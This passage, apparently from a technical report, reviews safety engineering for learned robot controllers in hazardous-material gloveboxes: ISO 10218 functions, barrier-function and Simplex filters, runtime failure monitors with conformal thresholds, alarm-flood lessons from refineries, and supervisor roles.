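| Protective stop | Mandatory | The hazardous functions that a protective device controls cease | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | Conditional | Protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Mandatory | Speed stays at or below 250 millimetres per second | PL d or SIL 2 |

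A protective stop triggers automatically, for example when someone crosses a light beam. An enabling function is typically a switch that a person holds down while working near the robot, and letting go stops the robot. Designers may choose a different level from the default, but they must then carry out and document a fuller risk assessment.

The standard also sorts robots into two classes. Weak robots that pose no significant hazard are Class I and need only PL b for most functions. Jacek Taczała of Mitsubishi Electric, which sells industrial robots, gives the Class I limits as 10 kilograms, 50 newtons and 250 millimetres per second. Taczała points out that the class depends on the robot's design, not its application. A small arm carrying plutonium oxide could therefore be Class I, with the lighter requirements, even though it could contaminate a building.

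Part 2 now includes the rules for robots that work alongside people without a fence. The rules limit force and pressure, and distinguish between a person who is pushed but can move away and a person whose hand is trapped. Meeting these limits can require speeds much lower than the general speed cap. For the screw-tightening job, Bricher and Müller calculated maximum speeds of 100 millimetres per second near the hands and 50 near the head.

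All of this protects people from the robot's movements. The scope of Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) leaves hazards that come from the job itself, such as welding, to the design of each application, so engineers have to work out the limits for the powder themselves. A speed cap is not enough. A robot that brakes from 0.5 metres per second in 0.3 seconds slows at about 1.7 metres per second squared, and the powder behaves as if someone had tilted the container by about 10 degrees. A stop that is safe for a bystander could therefore spill a full dish. The arm also needs a limit on acceleration, and a lower speed so that it can stop gently.

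ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025 Robots and Robotic Devices Safety* lists cybersecurity among the new requirements. This matters for learned controllers because a speed cap is a hard safety rule only if nobody can raise it over the network.

### Filtering the commands

A fixed limit has to be strict enough for the riskiest part of the workspace. If the arm is limited to 5 centimetres per second because the window is fragile, it must also move that slowly through the empty middle of the glovebox. A safety filter can instead tighten the limit as the arm approaches an object.

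The most common mathematical tool for this is the control barrier function. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter then requires

$$\dot{h} \ge -\gamma h$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a gain that the engineers choose. In words, the robot may use up its remaining safety only in proportion to how much is left. At the edge, $h$ is zero and the robot can't go any further.

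Many commands satisfy this condition, so the filter picks the one closest to what the learned controller asked for:

$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{cmd}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\gamma h(x)$$

A command that already satisfies the condition passes through unchanged. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes barrier functions as fast to compute and minimally invasive, and cites two earlier projects that attached them to vision-language-action models without retraining.

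Suppose the gripper is 15 centimetres from the glovebox wall, the margin is 5 centimetres and the gain is 2 per second. Then $h$ is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 metres, and the gripper may approach the wall at no more than 2 × 0.10 = 0.2 metres per second. At 10 centimetres from the wall, the cap is 0.1 metres per second, and at 5 centimetres it is zero. The gripper can still move sideways or back at any time.

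This works if the distance is right. Suppose that a camera measures it, and that the camera places the wall too far away. The table shows the highest approach speed that the filter would allow:

| True distance to the wall | Accurate camera | Reading 3 cm too long | Reading 6 cm too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 20 cm/s | 26 cm/s | 32 cm/s |
| 10 cm | 10 cm/s | 16 cm/s | 22 cm/s |
| 5 cm | 0 | 6 cm/s | 12 cm/s |
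| 2 cm | not reached | 0 | 6 cm/s |
| 0 cm (contact) | not reached | not reached | 2 cm/s |

With a 5-centimetre margin, overestimating the distance to the wall by 3 centimetres leaves 2 centimetres of real clearance. If the error is 6 centimetres, the gripper can touch the wall while the filter still calculates that it is a centimetre outside the margin. The mathematics is correct in each case, but it guarantees only that the estimated distance stays above 5 centimetres. Engineers therefore need a margin larger than the worst error they expect, which is hard to predict for clear glassware because depth cameras can miss it.

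Choosing the gain also involves a compromise, because a higher gain lets the arm keep its speed until it is closer to the margin but then makes it brake harder. The deceleration that the filter imposes equals the gain multiplied by the speed. With a gain of 2, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second starts to brake 25 centimetres before the margin, at 1 metre per second squared. With a gain of 17.5, it starts only 3 centimetres before the margin and has to brake at almost 9 metres per second squared, which would throw powder out of an open dish.

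### A barrier filter on a humanoid robot

In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a barrier filter with a gain of about 17.5 on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, which had to operate one of two neighbouring wall switches without hitting the other. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset steered the robot's arms, so this was teleoperation rather than a learned controller. However, the filter receives only arm commands, so the same design could also filter commands from a learned controller.

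Before work starts, software builds a model of the scene from the robot's head camera. It puts boxes around the wall and the wrong switch, but not around the chosen switch, so that the tool can reach it. The filter then checks all eight corners of the tool against the boxes about 50 times a second, with a margin of 5 centimetres. If the operator keeps pushing at the edge of the margin, the arm returns to its starting position and stays there until the operator recalibrates and restarts it.

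In each of 12 physical rounds, the operator tried to operate the chosen switch and then deliberately moved the tool towards the other one. The operator completed 10 of the 12 switch operations. Both failures came when the target changed and the tool couldn't properly reach the new switch. The tool never touched the wrong switch, and the deliberate approach triggered an automatic return in 11 of the 12 rounds.

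The joint sensors showed the tool going less than a millimetre past the margin, probably because the arm lags slightly behind its commands. But the distances come from the scene model, so the log would have shown the same figures even if the camera had placed the wrong switch 3 centimetres too far away.

In the remaining round, the arm froze for 61 seconds. The tool had moved past the edge of a box, into a position where the filter couldn't construct its limits, so the filter held the arm still. The arm couldn't leave that position while it was held, and the hold had no time limit, so it lasted until the operator called the arm back. This did no harm next to a switch with the power off, but a minute-long freeze at the mouth of the furnace would heat the powder.

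Liu and colleagues also ran a simulated task in which the robot pressed a button with one finger. The robot completed all nine runs safely with the full filter and five of nine without it. Six of the nine runs used inputs designed to cause trouble, so the four failures don't reflect the error rate in everyday use. The simulation also gave the filter the exact position of every object, which removes the problem in the table above.

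In the simulation, a weaker version of the filter exempted the whole button assembly from the limits, just as the physical tests exempted the whole chosen switch. A finger other than the index finger then pressed against the guard around the button with a force of 8 to 9 newtons. When the full version allowed only the tip of the index finger to touch the button, the other finger stopped pressing on the guard. In the glovebox, permission to put a container on a stand likewise shouldn't let the elbow touch the stand.

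The physical tests show that the filter can hold back an operator who is trying to reach the wrong switch, at least with simple boxes and a robot that stands still. They didn't include rounds without the filter, so they can't show how many mistakes it prevents in ordinary use.

### Switching to a simpler controller

A barrier filter modifies the learned controller's commands, while the Simplex design can hand control to another controller entirely. Simplex pairs a capable but not fully trusted controller with a simple, verified one. The capable controller runs the robot as long as the simple one could still take over and keep it safe. A switch transfers control just before that would no longer be possible.

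When the simple controller takes over matters most. The arm moving at 0.5 metres per second needed 13 centimetres to react and brake, so the controller can stop it in time if it takes over 15 centimetres from the window. At 10 centimetres, the arm will hit the window however well engineers have verified the controller.

In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, the British safety consultancy Adelard expects AI systems to use much the same arrangement, with a simpler system monitoring a less trustworthy part. Adelard doubts that a conventional system could take over the AI's job, since nobody would use AI for a job that a conventional system could do. It therefore expects most handovers to go to a person.

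The simple controller doesn't need to do the whole job. It could brake gently while keeping the container upright, or follow a fixed path to a tray. A fixed path is only safe if it is clear, though, and the clutter that made a learned controller worthwhile may also block that path.

Engineers also have to decide when to return control of the arm to the learned controller. If they do so as soon as the arm is clear of the limit, the controller may well repeat the same bad command, making the arm jerk back and forth at the boundary. Requiring a person to restart the controller, as Liu and colleagues did, avoids this but causes more interruptions.

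### Keeping a way to stop

A Simplex switch needs a map, worked out in advance, of all the situations from which the simple controller can recover. For an arm with seven joints in a cluttered box, such a map is hard to make without being far too cautious. Backup-based filters avoid the map by checking one possible way out at a time, while the robot works:

1. The filter takes the next short movement that the learned controller wants to make.
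2. It calculates how the robot could stop after that movement.
3. It checks the movement and the stop together against the limits, and allows for everything that nearby objects might do in the meantime.
4. If both pass, the robot makes the movement and the filter stores the stop. If either fails, the robot carries out the stop that the filter stored last time.

The robot starts with a safe stop available, and it makes a movement only if another safe stop will be available at the end of that movement. It can therefore always stop safely, however bad the next command is.

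*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to diffusion policies, learned controllers that generate a whole sequence of movements at once, much as π0.7's action expert does. Its filter may slow or stop the arm but never pushes it off the path the controller generated.

A barrier filter can cause distribution shift. It can push the arm sideways to avoid an obstacle, into a position that no demonstrator visited, and the controller may not recover. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes the same problem and addresses it by training the controller on more varied demonstrations. Römer and colleagues leave the robot's speed out of the controller's inputs, so that slowing the robot down doesn't give the controller unfamiliar inputs.

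In the main comparison, a real arm sorted blocks while a person took other blocks from the same table. The arm succeeded in 80% of runs with the path-keeping filter and 43% with a barrier filter. In simulation, the rates were about 70% and 4%. The 4% result suggests that the barrier filter suited the task very badly, and a better-tuned one might have done better. But it makes sense that barrier filters cause more trouble for a controller that has never encountered resistance than for a human operator, who can adapt when the arm resists.

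Across four combinations of controller and task, the success rate was about 80% with or without the path-keeping filter. Every run without the filter broke a safety limit, and the robot was in an unsafe state 56% of the time, compared with no violations when the filter was on. A state counted as unsafe if the robot could have hit the person too hard had the person moved in the worst possible way. The energy limits were as low as a thousandth of a joule, for contact with an eye.

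The filter takes about 0.2 milliseconds per check and can run 1,000 times a second, so it can react to something new while a controller such as π0.7 is still following a plan based on old images.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that a glovebox may not meet. Römer and colleagues assume a known upper bound on the measurement error, so if engineers allow for 3 centimetres and the camera is wrong by 6, the proof no longer applies. They designed the filter for moving obstacles and left fixed ones to future work. A person's hand eventually moves out of the way, but if a spatula lies across the path, the arm will stop in front of it and stay there. The filter also treats a stationary robot as safe, but a robot holding an open container near a furnace may not be.

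### Adelard's automated monitors

Adelard puts filters like these into a wider architecture with three kinds of automated monitor, according to what each one watches.

Environment monitors check that conditions match those the engineers designed the system for. A monitor for the glovebox arm could measure the light level, for example. But it is hard to turn "the cameras have a clear enough view" into a test that ordinary software can run, and a learned test has the same weaknesses as the controller. Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to spot unfamiliar inputs. It is often easier to change the environment, such as by adding lamps and a light sensor, or to limit the robot to a narrower range of conditions.

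Health monitors track signals inside the learned controller, such as confidence scores. These signals usually come from the same network that might be failing. Adelard warns that a confidence score is at best an approximation, and that nobody should treat it as a probability or use it to calculate reliability.

Behaviour monitors, such as speed caps, forbidden zones and barrier filters, check the controller's output against limits that engineers know to be safe. Their great advantage is that nobody needs to understand why the controller sent a command. However, they don't check whether the command was sensible, so the arm could stay within every limit and still put the container on the wrong stand.

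Adelard also separates the conditions in which the system is safe from those in which it works well. An arm moving slowly around an empty part of the glovebox is safe but does no useful work. An arm that carries containers quickly and accurately past the window may work well but could eventually break the glass. The normal operating range should lie inside both regions, and the monitors should intervene when the system leaves either one. In practice, nobody can define exactly where the system works well, because a learned controller can fail on unusual cases in the middle of that region.

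Tighter limits are easier to check, but they remove some of the benefit of using a learned controller. Adelard points out that if every output within the limits is safe, a random number generator restricted to those limits would be safe too. Good limits can show that the risk is tolerable, but UK operators also have to show that it is as low as reasonably practicable, and for this they need evidence that the learned controller is better than a conventional one.

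### Can a learned component carry a safety function?

So far, the learned controller operates the robot and conventional equipment keeps it safe. Some engineers want a neural network to perform safety functions too, such as detecting a person and stopping the robot. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), an ISO/IEC technical report, covers both arrangements. A more detailed successor is being developed, but its volume of worked examples was still a committee draft in April 2026.

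*Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (Michael Bearman, EHS Today, 2026) opposes relying on AI for safety. The strongest reason is that nobody can prove a low enough failure rate. The default for a protective stop is SIL 2, which allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about three million hours, or 340 years, without a dangerous failure. A hundred sensors running at once could accumulate those hours in three and a half years, if the test conditions matched the real ones. But retraining can introduce new errors anywhere in a network's behaviour, so engineers would have to repeat much of the testing after every update.

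Engineers don't usually prove the ratings of conventional devices this way either. They can instead add up the known failure rates of the parts and work out what each failure would do. They can't do this for the millions of parameters in a neural network.

One argument for AI-based detection is that a conventional sensor such as a laser scanner can't distinguish a person from a trolley, so it has to stop the robot for both. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, argue that conventional measures often restrict autonomous machines too much. The time that Bricher and Müller saved on the screw-tightening job supports this. For some hazards, such as a badly capped vial, there may be no suitable conventional sensor at all.

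In April 2025, the company Invanta announced a certified camera sensor that uses AI to detect people near machinery and stop the machines (*Safer industry thanks to AI*). The certification shows that an assessor can accept such a device. However, its rating, SIL 1, is one level below the default for a protective stop in a robot cell. A designer who wanted to use it there would have to justify the lower level with a full risk assessment or combine the sensor with another safeguard.

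European law allows learned safety components, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess those that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term may cover only systems that keep learning after installation, or also the much more common kind that learns beforehand and then stays fixed. Manufacturers of the common kind can't be sure whether they need the outside assessment.

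Designers can also make a learned component part of a safety function without fully realizing it. In Bricher and Müller's system, a neural network sent its result to a certified safety controller, which then passed a speed limit to the robot. The controller ensured that the limit reached the robot but couldn't check whether the network had detected the worker, so the whole chain was only as reliable as the network. One of the networks failed to detect people at all in certain poses.

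For hazardous materials, a reasonable compromise is to let learned components tighten the limits but never loosen them. The window, the furnace door and the glove ports don't move, so conventional equipment can guard them. A learned detector can add temporary no-go zones around movable objects, as in the Sellafield mock-up, where it detects sharp objects. If it misses a knife, the fixed limits still apply. However, the supervisor shouldn't come to rely on the extra zones. False detections can also cause problems. If the detector misclassifies the stand as a hazard and closes it off, an arm holding an open container will have nowhere to put it down.

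## Detecting failures and alerting people in time

A robot arm can stay within every limit on speed, force and position while a container slowly slips out of its gripper. Runtime monitors check for signs of such failures. Some make the robot stop or back away, while others alert a person. A monitor has to detect the problem early enough for the response to work, without raising so many false alarms that people stop taking them seriously.

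### What a monitor can watch

One useful sign of failure is an unfamiliar image. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, measure unfamiliarity with a pair of neural networks. They fix one network's parameters at random values and train the other to reproduce its outputs on images from successful runs. The two outputs nearly match on familiar images but differ more on unfamiliar ones, because the second network was not trained on similar images. The size of the difference is the unfamiliarity score.

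Learned controllers often cope with unfamiliar images, so Römer and colleagues also measure how much the controller's planned movements disagree. A controller that starts from random noise can produce many different plans from the same image. Suppose it produces eight plans for getting past a spatula. If four go left and four go right, the plans are far apart, but the controller has two clear options. If all eight go to different places, it probably has no good plan. Entropy separates these cases. The monitor divides the space around the gripper into cells and calculates

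$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of plans that put the gripper in cell $c$ at a given moment. Eight plans in one cell give an entropy of 0, two groups of four give 1, and eight plans in eight cells give 3. The monitor adds up the entropy over all the moments in the plan.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) describes a monitor that compares successive plans. Each new plan covers some of the same moments as the previous one, so if the two put the gripper in different places at the same moment, the controller is probably behaving erratically. A robot can also do the wrong thing consistently, so the monitor also uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. In *ActProbe* (2026), the planned movements alone were enough to predict failures before they became visible.

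Other monitors read the controller's internal activity. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Bhatt, Scheutz and Topcu, 2026) trains its monitor on the moments just before a failure, which improved early detection by up to 30% over the best learned alternative. The monitor also predicts the type of failure. *VLA-Scope* similarly classifies unfamiliar conditions, and identified the type of change correctly 91% of the time. A supervisor learns much more from "the camera has probably moved" than from a high risk score.

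Almost all of these methods depend on the controller's own cameras. A force sensor in the wrist still works when the window fogs up, and it can show that the gripper is pushing against something or that the container has become lighter. But losing 5 grams of powder changes the reading by only about 0.05 newtons, which would be hard to detect while the arm is accelerating.

Gas, heat and radiation sensors are also independent of the controller, but they often react only after harm has begun. At Los Alamos in 2020, for example, plutonium was already in the room when the air monitors sounded.

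### Setting a threshold from successful runs

Most of these monitors produce a score, and engineers have to decide how high it can go before the monitor raises an alarm. They rarely have many recorded failures to learn from, because causing failures on purpose can damage the robot or its surroundings. A method called conformal prediction needs only successful runs. In its simplest form, it works like this:

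1. Engineers record a number of successful runs, $M$. Here, $M$ is 50.
2. They note the highest score that the monitor gave during each run, and sort these 50 values from lowest to highest.
3. They choose the share of successful runs that they are willing to interrupt by mistake, $\delta$. Here it is 10%.
4. They calculate $(M+1)(1-\delta) = 51 \times 0.9 = 45.9$ and round it up to 46. The 46th value is the threshold.

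If the next successful run happens under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The run raises a false alarm only if that score ranks in the top five, which has a 5 in 51 chance, or 9.8%.

Even a monitor that produced random numbers would raise false alarms on at most 10% of successful runs, so the guarantee is no evidence that the monitor detects failures. A smaller $\delta$ raises the threshold, so the monitor raises fewer false alarms but misses more failures. With only ten runs to set the threshold, engineers can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, and a guarantee of 1% takes at least 99 runs.

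The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new run could just as well have been one of the recorded ones. A displaced camera or a new type of container breaks this assumption, yet a learned controller most needs monitoring in such unfamiliar conditions. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states that the guarantee covers only successful runs under familiar conditions, and tests its monitor experimentally outside those cases.

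Some monitors, such as those in *FailureSpot* (2026) and *SAFECAST* (2026), use a threshold that changes during the run, since scores may naturally rise when the robot grips an object and fall while it carries it. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty* keeps the threshold constant because unfamiliar conditions can slow the robot down. With a changing threshold, the monitor might then apply the limit meant for carrying before the robot has finished gripping the object.

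Bhatt and colleagues try to limit both missed failures and false alarms. On tasks that were new to the monitor, error rates stayed within the limits in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the alternatives. This is a large improvement, but error rates still exceeded the limits in at least 14% of runs.

### Predicting that a task will fail

Römer and colleagues tested their monitor on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They provoked failures by changing the objects or where things were. To keep one odd image from causing an alarm, the monitor added up each score over a short window of recent steps. The table shows three ways of combining the scores:

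| Alarm when | Type of threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged by mistake | Average time of alarm, as a share of the longest allowed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Conformal, changes during the run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores are high | Simpler, with no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score is high | Conformal, constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The conformal thresholds in the top row should have flagged between 1% and 10% of successful runs, but they flagged 16%. Their guarantee assumes that calibration and test runs are exchangeable, and most of the test runs broke this assumption because they used altered objects or positions. Each real task also had only ten calibration runs.

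The best row depends on what happens after an alarm. If the robot only pauses for a second, letting either score trigger an alarm may be worth the interruptions. Römer and colleagues suggest this version where failures could endanger people. If every alarm calls a supervisor to the glovebox, interrupting more than half of the successful runs would be intolerable.

The monitor's performance also varied a lot between tasks. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm, was 96% for chair pushing but only 66% for sorting blocks. Guessing would score 50%.

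As with the household tasks in *MANIGUARD*, a successful run may still be unsafe, because failure here means only that the robot doesn't finish the task in time. The alarm times are measured from the start of the run, so they don't show how much warning a person would have had.

### Forecasting the next second

*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) predicts hazards instead of failed tasks. Its controller is a world-action model, a network that generates both the robot's movements and images of what the cameras will see as a result. The model proposes 16 movement commands at a time, and its video part produces a low-resolution picture of where they would lead. A small separate network, Safe-Guard, calculates a risk score for the proposed commands from this picture, the current images, the robot's joint positions and the commands themselves.

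If the risk is too high, the robot backs away and the controller proposes different commands. In simulation, the robot stops after three rejections in a row. Safe-Guard's check takes 32 milliseconds, so it can run before every set of commands.

To train it, Shan and colleagues degraded expert movements, for example by speeding them up or loosening the grip. They ran the altered movements, mostly in simulation, and labelled each one by its physical outcome, such as a collision or a dropped object. This produced 25,434 examples, of which 7,392 were hazardous.

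They then tested the whole system on four simulated tasks, including hanging up a mug and passing an object between two arms. Each figure in the table comes from 80 trials:

| How the system chose which movements to reject | Hazardous trials, clean scenes | Hazardous trials, randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No rejections | 21.3% | 27.5% |
| At random, as often as Safe-Guard | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| Safe-Guard | 6.3% | 10.0% |
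| Perfect detector | 2.5% | 3.8% |

The random version matters because a robot that keeps backing away has fewer chances to cause harm, even if it can't recognise danger. Without this comparison, Shan and colleagues couldn't have told how much of Safe-Guard's improvement came from recognising danger and how much from doing less. In clean scenes, random rejection reduced hazardous trials from 17 to 15, which could easily be chance, while Safe-Guard reduced them to 5. Nearly all of Safe-Guard's benefit therefore came from rejecting the right movements, and task success didn't fall. A larger run of 400 randomised trials gave a similar result, with a drop from 27.0% to 10.8%.

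The forecast helped most with dropped objects. Shan and colleagues compared Safe-Guard with a geometric collision check that had the exact position of every object. The check reduced trials with unwanted contact from 52 to 11 out of 400, but it only reduced trials in which something fell or lost its support from 56 to 49, while Safe-Guard reduced them to 25. That is encouraging for the glovebox, where dropping the container may be worse than bumping something with it.

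On four tasks that Safe-Guard had not trained on, the share of hazardous trials fell from 29.8% to 17.3%, a smaller improvement. On a real arm with staged hazards, the number of hazardous runs fell from 43 to 6 out of 60, and Safe-Guard raised 3 false alarms in 60 runs without a hazard. Safe-Guard had extra training for the real arm on 258 examples that people had checked, so a new workplace would probably need its own examples too.

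A spill of fine powder would be harder to detect, because the forecast images measure only 160 by 192 pixels and the training hazards were mainly collisions, drops and faulty movements. The monitor might well predict a container tipping over, but it could miss a thin trail of powder.

Ten general-purpose AI models did much worse than Safe-Guard at judging the same kind of proposals. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 73.0% on 300 questions, or 81.0% with more information and some examples, while Safe-Guard averaged 94.2%. The general models often missed collisions when the commands were lists of joint angles. Their judgments also depended on whether a knife was visible rather than on where the person's hand was.

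### Watching a whole laboratory

*Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system built around a laboratory at the University of Liverpool, where three mobile robots work alongside chemists. Its stations use colour and depth cameras to locate people and send images to a vision-language model, which checks whether each person is wearing a lab coat and whether anyone might have collapsed. Separate infrared cameras monitor places such as hotplates for signs of fire.

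If someone is not wearing a lab coat, the system freezes the robots and plays a spoken warning. If the person still has no coat on after ten minutes, it messages colleagues. If someone seems to have collapsed or a hotplate is too hot, it messages people immediately and uses the model to choose where to move the robots out of the way.

The main scores are 88% for spotting hazards and 95% for decisions. Both come from recordings and simulated events, because starting real fires or staging collapses near moving robots would have broken the university's safety rules. In a 2025 preprint, Munguia-Galeano and colleagues had reported 97% for spotting hazards. That score fell to 88% after 900 images with up to three people, some partly hidden, were added. On these harder images, the best model for each task was right about posture 90% of the time and about lab coats 86% of the time.

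The better posture model recognised 97% of the simulated collapses but also flagged 17% of the images in which nobody had collapsed. It took 12 seconds per image, so if it ran continuously on images as difficult as the test set, it would raise about 50 false alarms an hour. The better lab-coat model missed 14% of the people without a lab coat.

The 95% for decisions needs even more care because it represents 19 successes in 20 trials, and the model achieved it only when ordinary software had removed unsafe positions from the list of places robots could go. Without any list, models succeeded in 2 to 6 trials out of 10. They sent robots to places that didn't exist, made them block each other or parked them too close to the accident. So most of the safety came from the ordinary software. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that these models can't yet be trusted to make safety decisions on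 their own but are promising for alerting people.

The fire check is simpler because it compares a temperature with a limit (55°C in the tests). A reading reaches the central computer in about 0.3 seconds, but Munguia-Galeano and colleagues warn that a solvent fire could spread before the robots could move away.

### Why most alerts can be false

A monitor can be highly accurate even though nearly all of its alerts are false. Suppose a robot carries out 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them hazardous. Its monitor catches 90% of the hazardous actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the safe ones. Each day, the monitor misses one hazardous action and raises 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about one alert in 12 is real.

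In general, if a share $h$ of actions is hazardous, the monitor catches a share $d$ of them and $f$ is its false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of alerts that are true} = \frac{h\,d}{h\,d + (1-h)\,f}$$

Because hazardous actions are so rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Catching all 10 hazardous actions instead of 9 would barely change the share of true alerts. The next table keeps the detection rate at 90% and varies the false-alarm rate:

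| False-alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1% | 9 | 809 | 1% |
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The 8.1% rate comes from testing Safe-Guard on 1,352 new examples, where it caught 92.5% of the hazards. Nearly half of those examples were hazardous, so false alarms didn't outnumber true ones. Balanced accuracy hides the problem in the same way, because it gives the rare hazardous actions as much weight as all the safe ones together. The monitor whose alarms are false 11 times out of 12 has a balanced accuracy of 94.5%.

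As a robot becomes safer, a larger share of its monitor's alerts are false. If a better controller causes one hazardous action a day instead of 10, the monitor still raises about 100 false alerts a day, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. People who see this many false alerts may start to ignore the monitor's alerts.

Engineers can have a second monitor check each alert before it reaches anyone. Suppose this monitor confirms 90% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones. Of the 109 alerts, about 18 remain, of which 8 are real. However, the system now misses nearly two hazardous actions a day instead of one. The calculation assumes that the two monitors make mistakes independently, so the second should use a different kind of sensor, such as a force or heat sensor.

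Another option is for the robot to respond to uncertain alarms automatically, with a brief retreat. Safe-Guard doesn't alert anyone when it rejects a movement. If each unnecessary retreat took two seconds, 809 of them would waste 27 minutes a day without taking up anyone's attention. A system could then call the supervisor only after repeated rejections. This works as long as backing away is itself safe.

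### What refineries have learned about alarms

Oil refineries and chemical plants have had this problem for decades. Their two main references are *Alarm Systems* (EEMUA 191, fourth edition, 2024), a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) drew on both for guidance that defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires an operator to act. A message that requires no action should go elsewhere, such as a log.

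The same guidance describes an alarm flood as more alarms than the operator can manage, for example over 10 in 10 minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below 5 in 10 minutes. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*.

A September 2022 fire at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, shows how a flood of alarms can delay the response to an important one. A flammable liquid overflowed into a drum meant for fuel gas, and the release and fire killed two workers. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) counted 3,712 alarms at one control desk in about 12 hours. The drum's high-level alarm worked and had high priority. It sounded at 6:10 p.m., but an operator didn't radio the workers outside until 6:17.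 The desk received 55 alarms between those times.

Another alarm indicated where the liquid was coming from. It sounded 22 times in one minute, and the investigators found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. Just six alarms accounted for almost half of all alarm activations in the last 75 minutes.

The refinery's monthly figures had looked good for most of that year. ISA-18.2 recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. But 1% of a month is 7.2 hours, so a system can meet the target even if it floods for hours in a single shift. EEMUA 191 also covers the period after an upset. It describes 20 to 100 alarms in 10 minutes as hard to cope with, and says operators are very likely to abandon the system above 100. According to the CSB, the refinery has since adopted this guidance and analyses its floods daily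 as well as monthly.

A low alarm count doesn't show that the alarms are useful. A table of typical targets from Emerson, which sells industrial control systems, sets the limit at 288 alarms per operator per day. The robot with 109 alerts would pass easily, even though 100 of them are false. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the British workplace safety regulator HSE, sets a better test: every alarm should be relevant, have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out.

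### A usable alert for the glovebox

Time is the easiest of these requirements to check. A container that slips from the gripper falls 10 centimetres in about 0.14 seconds, so no person could respond to an alert in time. The system has to prevent the fall automatically or warn of a weakening grip much earlier. If a furnace is heating by 5 degrees a minute and is 50 degrees below the temperature at which the powder becomes dangerous, a supervisor has ten minutes to respond, so an alert makes sense. HPOG's *Alarm handling* includes a checklist question about whether a plant has alarms that make people do something a machine should have done.

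The alert also needs to include instructions for the supervisor. If the monitor can identify the problem reliably, "Grip weakening, arm stopped above tray, check wrist camera before lowering" is much better than "Anomaly score 0.87".

ISA-18.2 includes several ways to prevent repeated alarms. With a deadband, a furnace alarm that starts at 600 degrees stops only once the temperature falls below, say, 590, so a reading that hovers around 600 causes one alarm instead of dozens. A delay makes the monitor wait until a signal has lasted for a set time, much like the sliding window that Römer and colleagues used. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that these two measures would have made the Toledo alarm flood more manageable, and that the operators could then have stopped the liquid. A delay uses up some of the warning time, so it suits the furnace better than the gripper.

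Software should also combine related alerts. If the glovebox window fogs up, then within a second or two the images become unfamiliar to the controller, the planned movements may conflict and the forecast may look risky. Three separate alerts would suggest three problems, so the software can instead send one message that the camera view is obscured. An independent light or humidity sensor could help confirm this.

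Supervisors may also want to silence an alert temporarily, for instance when glare keeps triggering it. ISA-18.2 allows this, usually with a timer that turns the alarm back on, and plants can prevent their most important alarms from being silenced. At Toledo, an operator had silenced two high-level alarms on a tower that was filling with liquid. In a glovebox, a silenced camera alert should at least stay visible on the screen, because the glare may also be affecting the controller.

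Even a well-designed alert is a limited safeguard. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm that depends on a person's response counts for at most a tenfold reduction in risk, unless the whole arrangement meets the stricter standard for safety systems. The monitor in the earlier example would probably fall short of even that. If it catches 90% of hazardous actions and the supervisor responds correctly to 90% of the true alerts, together they stop only 81% of hazardous actions, and about two a day still get through.

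## What the human supervisor can and cannot do

A supervisor who responds correctly to 90% of alerts is a reasonable assumption for some jobs and a very optimistic one for others. It depends on what the supervisor can see, what they have to decide and how long they have. The word "supervisor" covers at least five roles:

| Role | What the person sees | What the person decides | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
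| Teleoperating | The arm, through a window or cameras, and sometimes forces felt through the hand controller | Every movement | Continuous, with corrections every second or so |
| Sharing control | The same view, often with guidance from software | The route and speed, while software handles something else, such as the gripper's angle | Continuous, with fewer corrections |
| Approving each step | The next step and the results of the automatic checks | Whether the step goes ahead | As long as the robot can safely wait |
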